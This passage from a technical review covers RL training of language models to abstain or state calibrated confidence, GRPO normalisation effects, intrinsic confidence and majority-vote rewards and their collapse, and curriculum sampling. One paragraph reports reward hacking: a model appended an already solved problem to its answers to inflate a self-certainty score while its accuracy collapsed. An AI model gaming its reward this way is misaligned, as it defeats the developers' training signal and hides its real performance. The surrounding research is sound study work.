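|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

At the highest reward, the smaller model, Granite, stopped answering altogether. This may have been the best policy rather than a failure of training. Granite got 47% of the questions right before training. If it can't tell which of its answers are right, each has about a 47% chance of being right, which is below the 65% threshold, so it does best by always abstaining. Qwen started at 67.5% and had more to gain from answering.

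### The collapse into constant abstention

Training can also lead a model to abstain when answering would have earned a higher reward. Gao, Huang and colleagues (*KARL*, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with the +1, 0, −1 reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With 64 questions in each training batch, the model soon abstained on every question. All rollouts then had the same reward, so the advantages were zero and the model could not recover.

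They attribute the collapse to groups of rollouts that contain only abstentions and wrong answers, which are the most common kind of group with abstentions early in training. In a group with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", the mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65. Abstention always gets a positive advantage in such groups, even when further training could have taught the model to answer the question. Because these groups are so common, the model becomes more inclined to abstain in general before it has learned what it can answer.

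The collapse doesn't always happen. In the final comparison in *KARL*, Llama trained with the same reward abstained on 54% of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 83%. Models can also fail in the opposite way, by never abstaining. Jha and colleagues found that Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before training. After reinforcement learning with a small penalty for abstaining, the rate was 0%, since there were practically no abstentions to reinforce. A supervised stage in which 30% of the target answers were "I don't know" fixed this, but the model then gave far fewer right answers.

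Gao and colleagues make the reward depend on all the rollouts in a group. If at least one rollout is right, right answers earn +1, and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which gives errors and abstentions the same score and so removes the early incentive to abstain. The second stage uses the group-based reward for every question. The table shows Llama's results on Natural Questions.

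| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 56% |
| +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |

Compared with the +1, 0, −1 reward, KARL adds 7.8 right answers and 5.2 wrong ones per hundred questions. This is an improvement if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a confidence target below 60%. It would be a worse result for the pharmacist, whose target is higher than that.

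KARL's reward also implicitly sets a confidence threshold for answering, which nobody chose. The formula implies that when all eight rollouts in a group attempt an answer, answering earns more on average than abstaining if the chance of being right is above about 20%. The threshold would be lower with larger groups. A developer who wants a particular threshold needs to write it into the reward.

### A model that ignored its target

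Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a single model to work at any level of caution. For each training question, they drew a random confidence target t between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt with the scoring rule, and applied a penalty of t/(1 − t). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024.

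The model learned to abstain, but its behavior hardly depended on the target. It declined too many questions when the target was 0, even though guessing carried no penalty, and still gave wrong answers when the target was 1. Wu and colleagues concluded that random targets made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

They therefore took the target out of the prompt. The model now states a confidence c with its answer, and a program replaces the answer with "I don't know" if c is below the user's target. To train this, they rescale the rewards to +1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which leaves the threshold at t. They then average the reward over all targets from 0 to 1. For a right answer, the average is

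c + ∫ (2t − 1) dt from c to 1 = 2c − c²

Averaged across all targets, the reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. Both equal z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so this is the RLCR reward. Training a model to state calibrated confidence is therefore the same as training it to do well on average across all targets.

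This worked well on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. With a cut-off of 50%, the model either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 78% of the problems, compared with 39% for a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. It was also slightly more accurate when neither model abstained (39.5% against 36.1%).

The same model, trained only on mathematics, did much worse on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70, so some of what it learned carried over. But it knew only 5.8% of the answers and was right about whether to answer or abstain on 54% of the questions, while a model that always abstained would have scored 94%. These results suggest that the ranking of answers transfers to new subjects better than the level of confidence, which a fixed cut-off depends on, although Wu and colleagues describe calibration itself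 as a skill that transfers.

They also had the model state its confidence in each step of a solution, so that an interface could highlight doubtful steps instead of hiding the whole answer. Training used only the correctness of the final answer and treated the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution. On BeyondAIME, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct.

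### How the target disappears

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) found a more specific reason why the earlier model ignored its target. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes most of the information about the penalty.

For example, a group might have six right answers and two wrong ones. A target of 0.5 sets the penalty at 1, and a target of 0.9 sets it at 9.

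| | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right and wrong answers | +1 and −1 | +1 and −9 |
| Mean reward | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 4.33 |
| Wrong answer's advantage, with division | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Wrong answer's advantage, without division | −1.5 | −7.5 |

When a group contains only two kinds of outcome, dividing by the standard deviation of its rewards makes an error count the same whether the user asked for 50% or 90% confidence. If a share ρ of the rollouts gets the higher reward, their advantage is √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and the advantage of the rest is −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), whatever the two rewards are.

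When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, training pushes the model to abstain. When it contains only right answers and abstentions, training pushes the model to answer. Under the threshold rule, the push to abstain should be weak at a target of 0.1, where the penalty for an error is 0.11, and strong at a target of 0.9, where the penalty is 9. After the division, the push is equally strong at both targets, so the model learns one general level of caution and applies it to every target.

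Advantages depend on the target only in groups that include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If four rollouts are right, two are wrong and two abstain, each abstention gets an advantage of −0.30 at a target of 0.5 and +0.42 at 0.9. But these groups were rare and became rarer during training, and increasing the group size from 8 to 16 rollouts didn't solve the problem.

The solution is to subtract the mean but skip the division. Bereket and Leskovec had earlier made the same change for a different reason, because the division made forecasts overconfident. In their simplest experiment, a tiny model learned how often events in 20 categories occurred by choosing among probabilities from 1% to 99%. With the division, it ended up predicting 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category with a true rate above 50%. Removing the division reduced the ECE from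 0.239 to 0.002.

Their analysis shows that this bias reinforces itself. Once most forecasts for an event are above 50%, the rewards vary most when the event doesn't happen, because the highest forecasts are then penalized heavily. Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalties that would correct the overconfidence.

In both problems, the size of a reward carries information that the division removes. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards carry less information for it to remove. He and colleagues trained a model on such rewards with and without the division and got almost the same accuracy (58.5% and 58.2%).

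### Keeping the penalties manageable

Without the division, the penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as the target approaches 1, reaching 99 at a target of 0.99. A few errors on questions with high targets can then dominate an update and make training unstable.

He and colleagues' method, RLEC, multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b is a number between 0 and 1. A right answer earns (1 − t)ᵇ, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹. The expected reward for answering is then

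(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ × (p − t)

which is still positive exactly when p is above t. At a target of 0.9, the rewards are as follows.

| b | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −9 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | −2.85 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The penalty for an error is always nine times the reward for a right answer, but questions with high targets influence training less when b is larger. With b = 1, all rewards are between −1 and 1.

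Each fixed value of b had a drawback. With b = 0, the model learned early to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b = 1, training was stable, but the model barely distinguished the targets. With b = 0.5, it distinguished them only after about 400 training steps. RLEC therefore raises b steadily from 0 to 1, so that the model learns to distinguish the targets while the signal is strong and training then stabilizes.

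The schedule matters less than removing the division. At the end of training, the model with b fixed at 0.5 met its targets slightly better than the scheduled one, and its overall accuracy when it had to answer was only 0.2 points lower. He and colleagues preferred the schedule mainly because it preserved more of the model's ability on hard mathematics and separated the targets earlier. They ran each setting only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

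### Whether the model meets its targets

The main experiments used two Qwen3 base models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The training set combined 15,000 mathematics problems with 15,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer them. One question in ten had a target of 0, and the rest had random targets of up to 0.9.

The smaller model abstained more often when the target was higher. Across eight tests, it abstained on about 19% of the questions at a target of 0.1 and on 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues repeated the earlier method with the division, the abstention rates for different targets were almost identical.

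It still missed the highest target, with 81% accuracy against a target of 90%. A model that judged its chances correctly would have exceeded 90%, because it would have answered only when its chance of being right was above that level. The shortfall varies greatly between tests. The next table gives the average shortfall, in percentage points, over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. If a model's accuracy is 70% at a target of 0.8, the shortfall is 10; if its accuracy is above the target, the shortfall is 0. The worst possible average is 45.

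| Test | RLEC, 4B | RLEC, 30B | Ordinary RLVR, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| HotpotQA | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (science subjects) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.0 | 0 | 22.1 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 15.7 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 25.9 | 20.9 | 26.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual knowledge) | 38.1 | 36.8 | 37.2 |

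Both models came close to their targets on MMLU-Pro and on the kinds of questions they had trained on. On GSM8K this required little abstaining, since even the smaller model got 92% right when it had to answer everything. The larger model's result on AIME is more impressive, because it met every target despite getting only 27% right when it had to answer.

The scoring method explains one of the smaller model's worst results, an average shortfall of exactly 9.0 on AIME. He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers no questions at a given target, so a model that abstains on everything at 0.9 and meets all the other targets gets that same score. A user who set a target of 0.9 would be disappointed to get no answers from such a model, but wouldn't be misled. RLCR's overall shortfall among the 4-billion-parameter models was also exactly 9.0, and the same scoring rule accounts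 for most of RLEC's apparent advantage over it.

The serious failure was on factual knowledge. The larger model's shortfall on SimpleQA Verified implies that only about 9% of the answers it gave were right, on average over the targets above 0. The ordinary RLVR model's answers were about as unreliable. RLEC did less badly there, probably because it abstained more often, but it was not much better at choosing which questions to answer. A user who asked for 90% confidence on obscure facts would still have received mostly wrong answers.

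The training data may partly explain this. The mathematics problems test reasoning and the HotpotQA questions come with documents, so the model got little training in judging whether it remembered an isolated fact. He and colleagues expect better training data to help but haven't tested this.

Learning to abstain did not reduce the models' ability much. With a target of 0, which means the model should answer everything, RLEC got 57.4% of all questions right at the smaller size and 64.1% at the larger, compared with 58.2% and 64.0% for ordinary RLVR.

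The target also gives fine control over how often the model abstains. On two years of AIME problems, He and colleagues varied the target in steps of 0.01, with 1,024 samples for each. Abstention rose steadily with the target, and accuracy on answered problems generally met it, even between 0.90 and 0.95, which is beyond the range used in training. As the target rose from low levels, the model at first withheld mostly wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones. A company could therefore set a moderate target on such problems and lose few correct answers.

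### Released models

Commercial models also vary in how well they judge which obscure facts they know. Wu and colleagues asked several of them, without further training, to state their confidence in their SimpleQA answers. GPT-5 got 43.8% of the questions right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 and a calibration error of 0.10 (on a smoothed version of ECE). Gemini 2.5 Pro got 54.5% right, but its AUROC was 0.56 and its calibration error was 0.45.

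If GPT-5 had abstained whenever its stated confidence was below 50%, it would have either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer on 73% of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done so on 54.7%, barely above its accuracy without abstaining, because it stated high confidence almost regardless of whether it was right. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

GPT-5 was also among the models that abstained more when Kalai and colleagues raised the stated confidence target. Neither result shows how OpenAI trained GPT-5. The behavior could come from a penalty for errors, supervised examples of declining to answer, or something else.

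## Using the model's own confidence as the reward

Calibration and abstention rewards need an answer key, because they depend on whether each answer was right. Answer keys are expensive. Experts have to solve hard mathematics problems before a program can check a model's solutions, and many software projects lack the tests needed to check new code. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human checking costs more as models' reasoning gets longer, and that on the hardest problems even experts may need a model's help to find the errors.

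In 2025, several groups tried to train models on questions without reference answers. They rewarded the models for confidence or consistency, because confident and consistent answers are right more often than others. Researchers call such a reward intrinsic because it depends only on the model's own outputs or probabilities.

### Four formulas

Suppose an answer has T tokens. At step t, the model assigns a probability pₜ(j) to each token j in its vocabulary of V tokens, then writes the token yₜ.

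Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards "self-certainty". This measures how far the model's probabilities are, on average, from a uniform distribution:

r = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(V · pₜ(j))

Self-certainty is zero when all tokens are equally probable, and it has no upper limit.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collect the formulas of about fifteen methods. RENT, also from 2025, rewards low entropy:

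r = −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

A reward equal to negative entropy can't exceed zero. With a vocabulary of four tokens, and the remaining probability split equally among the other three, raising the top token from 97% to 99.7% lowers the entropy only from 0.17 to 0.02 but raises self-certainty from 2.1 to 3.8. Self-certainty therefore keeps rewarding a model for making unlikely tokens even less likely.

RLSC rewards the probability of the whole sequence:

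r = p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T)

Using the product of the token probabilities as the reward favors short answers. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of 20 tokens scores 0.36 and one of 200 tokens scores 0.00004. Some methods avoid this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, uses a majority vote. The model answers a question N times, and

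r = 1 if the rollout's final answer is the most common one, and 0 otherwise

The most common answer wins even if it has fewer than half the votes. R-Zero, which also generates its own problems, uses the same reward. Voting requires final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers.

In most of these experiments, the intrinsic reward replaces the right-or-wrong reward in GRPO. With a majority-vote reward, a question stops contributing to training once all rollouts agree. Rewards based on token probabilities, however, hardly ever give two rollouts exactly the same score, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Training can therefore keep pushing a model towards higher confidence on questions it already answers the same way every time.

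### Being sure and being right

RLCR also rewards confidence, but only when the answer is right. To compare RLCR with an intrinsic reward, suppose the intrinsic reward equals the model's confidence in its answer. EMPO, one of the methods that He and colleagues list, works much like this. Its reward for each answer is the share of rollouts that have the same meaning.

| | Reward equal to confidence | RLCR reward |
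|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Right, 50% confident | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, 50% confident | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | 0.90 | −0.81 |

The intrinsic reward always increases with the model's confidence, whether or not its answer is correct, so it doesn't encourage calibration. RLCR instead rewards the model for being confident when its answer is correct.

### Early gains

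Even so, the first results were impressive. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, then tested how well it solved mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500), wrote programs (LiveCodeBench) and predicted a program's output (CRUXEval).

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
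| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On mathematics, both intrinsic rewards came close to training on true answers, and self-certainty did better on code. However, after ten training steps the self-certainty model had already reached 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500, slightly above its final scores. The model trained on true answers had reached 75.8% and 59.6% by then and kept improving.

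Some of the gains came from learning to respond coherently. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, mainly because training largely stopped it from producing repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts.

Zhao and colleagues also saw a model exploit the reward. When they measured self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when they measured self-certainty with the current version of the model.

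Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions without their answers. With 64 votes per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA's science questions, its accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Within months, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy rewards in *No Free Lunch*. Accuracy usually rose for fewer than 20 training steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving. Most of the early improvement came from better instruction following, and models that were already instruction-tuned gained little. As training went on, the models also became less likely to use words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning.

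### Sharpening

He and colleagues attribute both the early gains and the later decline to sharpening, in which training makes the model's favored answers more probable, whether they are right or wrong. They start from a standard training objective, the average reward minus β times the model's drift from where it was at the start of the round. Drift here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The optimum multiplies each rollout's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the rollout's reward, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

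With a majority vote, r is 1 for the favored answer and 0 for the others. If the favored answer starts with probability p, one fully optimized round changes this to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

For p = 0.6 and β = 1, that is 1.63/(1.63 + 0.40), or about 80%. The next round starts from that 80% and gives about 92%. The table also includes a second answer that starts at 30%.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
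|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favored answer | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Second answer | 30% | 15% | 6% | 2% |

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. Accuracy on this question rises from 60% to 97% if the favored answer is right, but falls from 30% to 2% if the second answer is right, and the model then becomes almost certain of a wrong answer.

The value β = 1 is only for illustration. The default experiments by He and colleagues had no drift penalty, and each real update moves only part of the way to the optimum. The calculation also measures drift from the model at the start of each round. If the penalty applied to drift from the original model, the favored answer would stop at 80% with β = 1. With β = 0.005, a value they tested, the same formula gives a limit of practically 100%. This may be why the penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

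They prove that the favored answer's probability converges to 100% under two assumptions:

- The most common answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to that round's optimum.

To check the assumptions, they trained the model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The most common answer never changed. On one problem, its share of the votes rose from under 7% to 99% in 50 steps. Ordinary training uses far fewer rollouts (eight in their default setup), so an answer the model only slightly favors can easily lose a vote. Training on many questions together can also change which answer the model favors on each of them.

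He and colleagues give a full proof only for the majority-vote reward. For the entropy and sequence-probability rewards, they give a proof sketch based on the idea that more probable answers get higher rewards. Self-certainty also favors concentrated probabilities, but it doesn't fit the sketch because a more probable answer need not have higher self-certainty.

### Votes that elect the wrong answer

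Taking more votes reduces chance errors but, like any repeated sampling, can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that extra votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the right answer wins the majority vote 27% of the time with nine rollouts and 15% of the time with 25.

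Without outside information, a developer generally can't tell when a model's most likely answer is wrong, so the method Wang and colleagues propose targets only chance errors. It updates the model more cautiously on questions where the votes are split. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

Other fixes have brought modest gains. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give more weight to rollouts whose reasoning steps the model is confident about, and report a relative improvement of 13.1% on AIME 2025. This weighting can select a correct answer that most rollouts missed, but only if the model is more confident in the reasoning behind it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports, in one set of results, an average of 59.7% on four mathematics tests, compared with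 57.6% for ordinary TTRL.

### Rise and collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, the majority-vote reward worked as well as a reward based on the true answers, and sometimes better. Later, the model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more often, but its accuracy fell. The training reward rose steadily, so it would not have revealed the decline on its own.

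To check whether poor settings caused the decline, they varied four settings for each of five intrinsic rewards. Performance eventually declined in nearly every run. With majority voting as the reward, even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Self-certainty led to the mildest decline, and with some settings performance barely changed.

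Training collapsed much faster under some settings. With 32 rollouts per question, majority-vote training collapsed within 180 steps, but with eight rollouts it lasted a full pass through the data. This fits the theory, since a larger vote picks the favored answer more reliably. Making many small updates from one batch of rollouts caused a collapse within 20 steps, probably because the rewards no longer matched the changing model.

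The way a model failed depended on the formula:

- Rewarding sequence probability led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Once a model starts repeating a phrase, the next token is easy to predict, so each repetition lowers the average entropy. Rewarding the average log-probability had the same effect.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined more gradually.

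He et al. also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability as the reward. Training changed whether the model's top answer was right on only three problems, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in what it already preferred. The outcome mostly depended on whether the most confident of the eight rollouts was right.

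### Where intrinsic rewards help

The collapse may not happen when there are few training problems. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that, with a small set, the model memorizes a few answers without changing its general behavior much. After training on 32 problems, it had drifted about half as far from the original model as it had after training on 512.

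This makes intrinsic rewards better suited to adapting a model to a small set of questions, as TTRL does. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a collapse.

Rewarding a model's own answers can improve it even when those answers are wrong. In one experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 training problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. In another experiment, the model's most confident answer was usually wrong on six problems, and training on any one of them corrected its answers to two other problems. The model had also corrected those two when it trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to fix, and the result doesn't show how common such gains are.

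The model can't have learned correct solutions from wrong answers. It may have learned to finish its answers properly or to give its most common answer more consistently, which would help on any problem where that answer is right. But on the 32 training problems, almost all of its sampled answers came to be the same wrong one for each problem, so repeated sampling would no longer reveal those errors.

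Sharpening doesn't explain all of the gains. If training only reinforced the original model's most common answer to each question, the trained model could do no better than the original model's majority vote. On one mathematics test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% with a majority vote over 1,024 answers, but after TTRL a single answer was right 68.1% of the time. The model's most common answer must have changed on many questions, contrary to the theorem's first assumption. Learning from some questions probably improved its answers to others, an effect that an analysis of one question at a time leaves out.

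### The collapse as a measurement

He and colleagues trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with the majority-vote reward and recorded when each one collapsed. The models that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers, so the timing of the collapse could help predict that gain. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps.

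A developer could use this test to choose a base model before starting a full training run. The test used 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for training each of them on true answers. It also predicted the gains better than a common alternative, which compares how often a model solves a problem in one attempt with how often it does so in 256.

He and colleagues say the test needs no answer key. However, they define the collapse as the point where the vote-based rewards match the true rewards less than 1% of the time, and measuring this requires true answers. A developer without them would need another sign of collapse, such as near-total agreement among rollouts. Seven models are also too few to show how well the test would work on others.

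### Shrinking answers in code

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested intrinsic rewards on programming in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* They left out majority voting because programs that do the same thing can look very different. Their main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. They trained it on 6,753 programming problems with four rewards: self-certainty, token entropy, average log-probability, and the gap between the two most probable tokens.

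Early in training, the model's answers averaged about 7,300 tokens. By step 100 they had shrunk to between 731 and 1,049 tokens, depending on the reward, while a model trained on real test results still averaged about 5,300 tokens per answer. The shorter answers contained much less reasoning and more repetition.

Accuracy on LiveCodeBench followed the same pattern. The model trained with the entropy reward briefly led with 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 for the model trained on test results. The self-certainty model fell to 9.3% by step 200. In a few runs, the model instead ended up giving repetitive answers that filled the limit of about 8,000 tokens.

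Training on self-certainty also raised the model's confidence in right and wrong programs alike, so confidence separated the two less well than in the model trained on test results. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where confidence best separated right from wrong answers after training with Intuitor. Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song worked on both studies. The difference could come from the subject, the model or the length of training, but neither study shows which.

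Results varied among the larger models. Qwen3-4B scored 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench when trained on self-certainty and 34.6% when trained on test results, and the advantage lasted until training ended at step 105. On a later version of the benchmark, the two methods were practically equal (26.3% and 26.5%). With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, training on test results was clearly better, and all four intrinsic rewards led to shorter answers.

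Jin and colleagues also tried random rewards on two of the models. With a longer answer limit, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench using random rewards and 14.5% using the best intrinsic reward. Random rewards also beat all four intrinsic rewards on AIME. An early gain from rewarding confidence is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the confidence signal.

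Small datasets were less effective at preventing collapse in coding than in mathematics. When the model trained on 279 LiveCodeBench problems, its answers began to collapse at around step 70, and the self-certainty model's accuracy on those problems fell from 16% to 10%. In He and colleagues' experiments, 279 problems would be more than the largest dataset on which training remained stable but fewer than the smallest on which it collapsed.

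Intrinsic rewards could still save some of the work of writing tests if a developer used them only at the start of training. After 50 steps on self-certainty and 40 on real test results, the model scored 15.1%, about the same as when it trained on test results throughout. With 105 steps on self-certainty before the same 40 on test results, it reached only 12.0%. Models trained on entropy for 105 steps recovered better, reaching 14.8%.

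### Letting the model check its work

A model can also supply a reward by checking its own answers, which is sometimes much easier than finding them. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The player has to search for the right combination but can check one with a single calculation. The model wrote a solution and then judged whether it was correct, and that judgment was used as the reward.

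This worked much better than rewarding the average log-probability. Around step 200 the model's judgments became less accurate, apparently because it had found wrong solutions that passed its own checks. Its judgments later recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version learned with only one of the two checking prompts, so the method depends on how well the model follows instructions.

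The advantage comes from how easy the puzzle is to check. If a model recalls a drug dose incorrectly, it can't check the dose with a similar calculation, and if it relies on the same memory again, it will probably accept the wrong dose as correct.

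## Choosing and weighting training examples by uncertainty

Developers also use a model's uncertainty to choose which questions it trains on, or which parts of its answers count most in training. The uncertainty isn't part of the reward, which usually still comes from an answer key. Developers usually aim for higher accuracy with the same amount of computation.

### Why mixed results teach the most

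GRPO learns most from questions that the model answers inconsistently, and nothing from a group with identical rewards. If the model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, a right-or-wrong reward has a variance of p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. The probability that all G rollouts get the same reward is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Chance of being right | Variance of the reward | No update with 8 rollouts | No update with 32 rollouts |
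|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 66% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 92% | 72% |

The figures are the same for chances of 20%, 5% and 1%.

A group with both right and wrong answers has a fairly strong effect on training even when the split is uneven. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 8.0 when four answers are right and to 5.3 when only one is. The model therefore learns little from hard questions mainly because it rarely gets any of the eight answers right.

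Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured how common the problem is. Qwen3-1.7B got 34% of 37,970 mathematics problems wrong in all eight attempts and 17% right in all eight. During training on randomly chosen problems, all rollouts received the same reward in 62% of groups of four, 48% of groups of eight, and 31% of groups of 32. Larger groups reduce the waste only slowly because the model almost always or almost never solves many of the problems.

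### Discarding questions after sampling

The best-known remedy is the "dynamic sampling" step of DAPO, a training recipe that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built on GRPO. The model answers each question 16 times. The program discards every question whose 16 answers are all right or all wrong, then samples more questions until the batch of 512 is full.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and added their techniques one at a time. Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024, four other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling brought it to 50%. Generating the discarded rollouts took extra computation, but training needed fewer steps and less time to reach the same accuracy. In this setup, each batch had to wait for its longest answers anyway.

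*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, found that with eight rollouts per question, dynamic sampling increased the computation needed for training without improving accuracy.

The filter also discards many hard questions that the model could learn from. With eight rollouts, a question that the model solves 5% of the time gets both right and wrong answers only about a third of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this narrows training to questions of medium difficulty. Its method keeps sampling answers to the same question until it has enough right and wrong ones or reaches a limit.

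### Predicting which questions will help

Koyluoglu's method chooses questions before the model answers them, to avoid wasting rollouts. The untrained model first attempts every question eight times, and the program sorts the questions into nine bins by the number of right answers. For each bin, the program keeps an estimate of how much the rewards in a group vary, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It then draws a random value from each bin's estimated range and takes a question from the bin with the highest draw.

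This rule, called Thompson sampling, mostly picks bins where the rewards vary a lot, but it sometimes returns to a bin it hasn't tried for a while. Returning is useful because the model may later be able to solve questions it couldn't solve at first.

Koyluoglu compared this with random sampling, using the same number of training rollouts for both. The comparison covered ten ways of dividing the rollouts between questions and used the best learning rate for each method. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on new problems after 250 steps with eight questions per step. Before training, the model scored 37.5%.

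| Method | Accuracy | Training groups with no update | Rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Filtering once, before training | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
| Dynamic sampling (DAPO) | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

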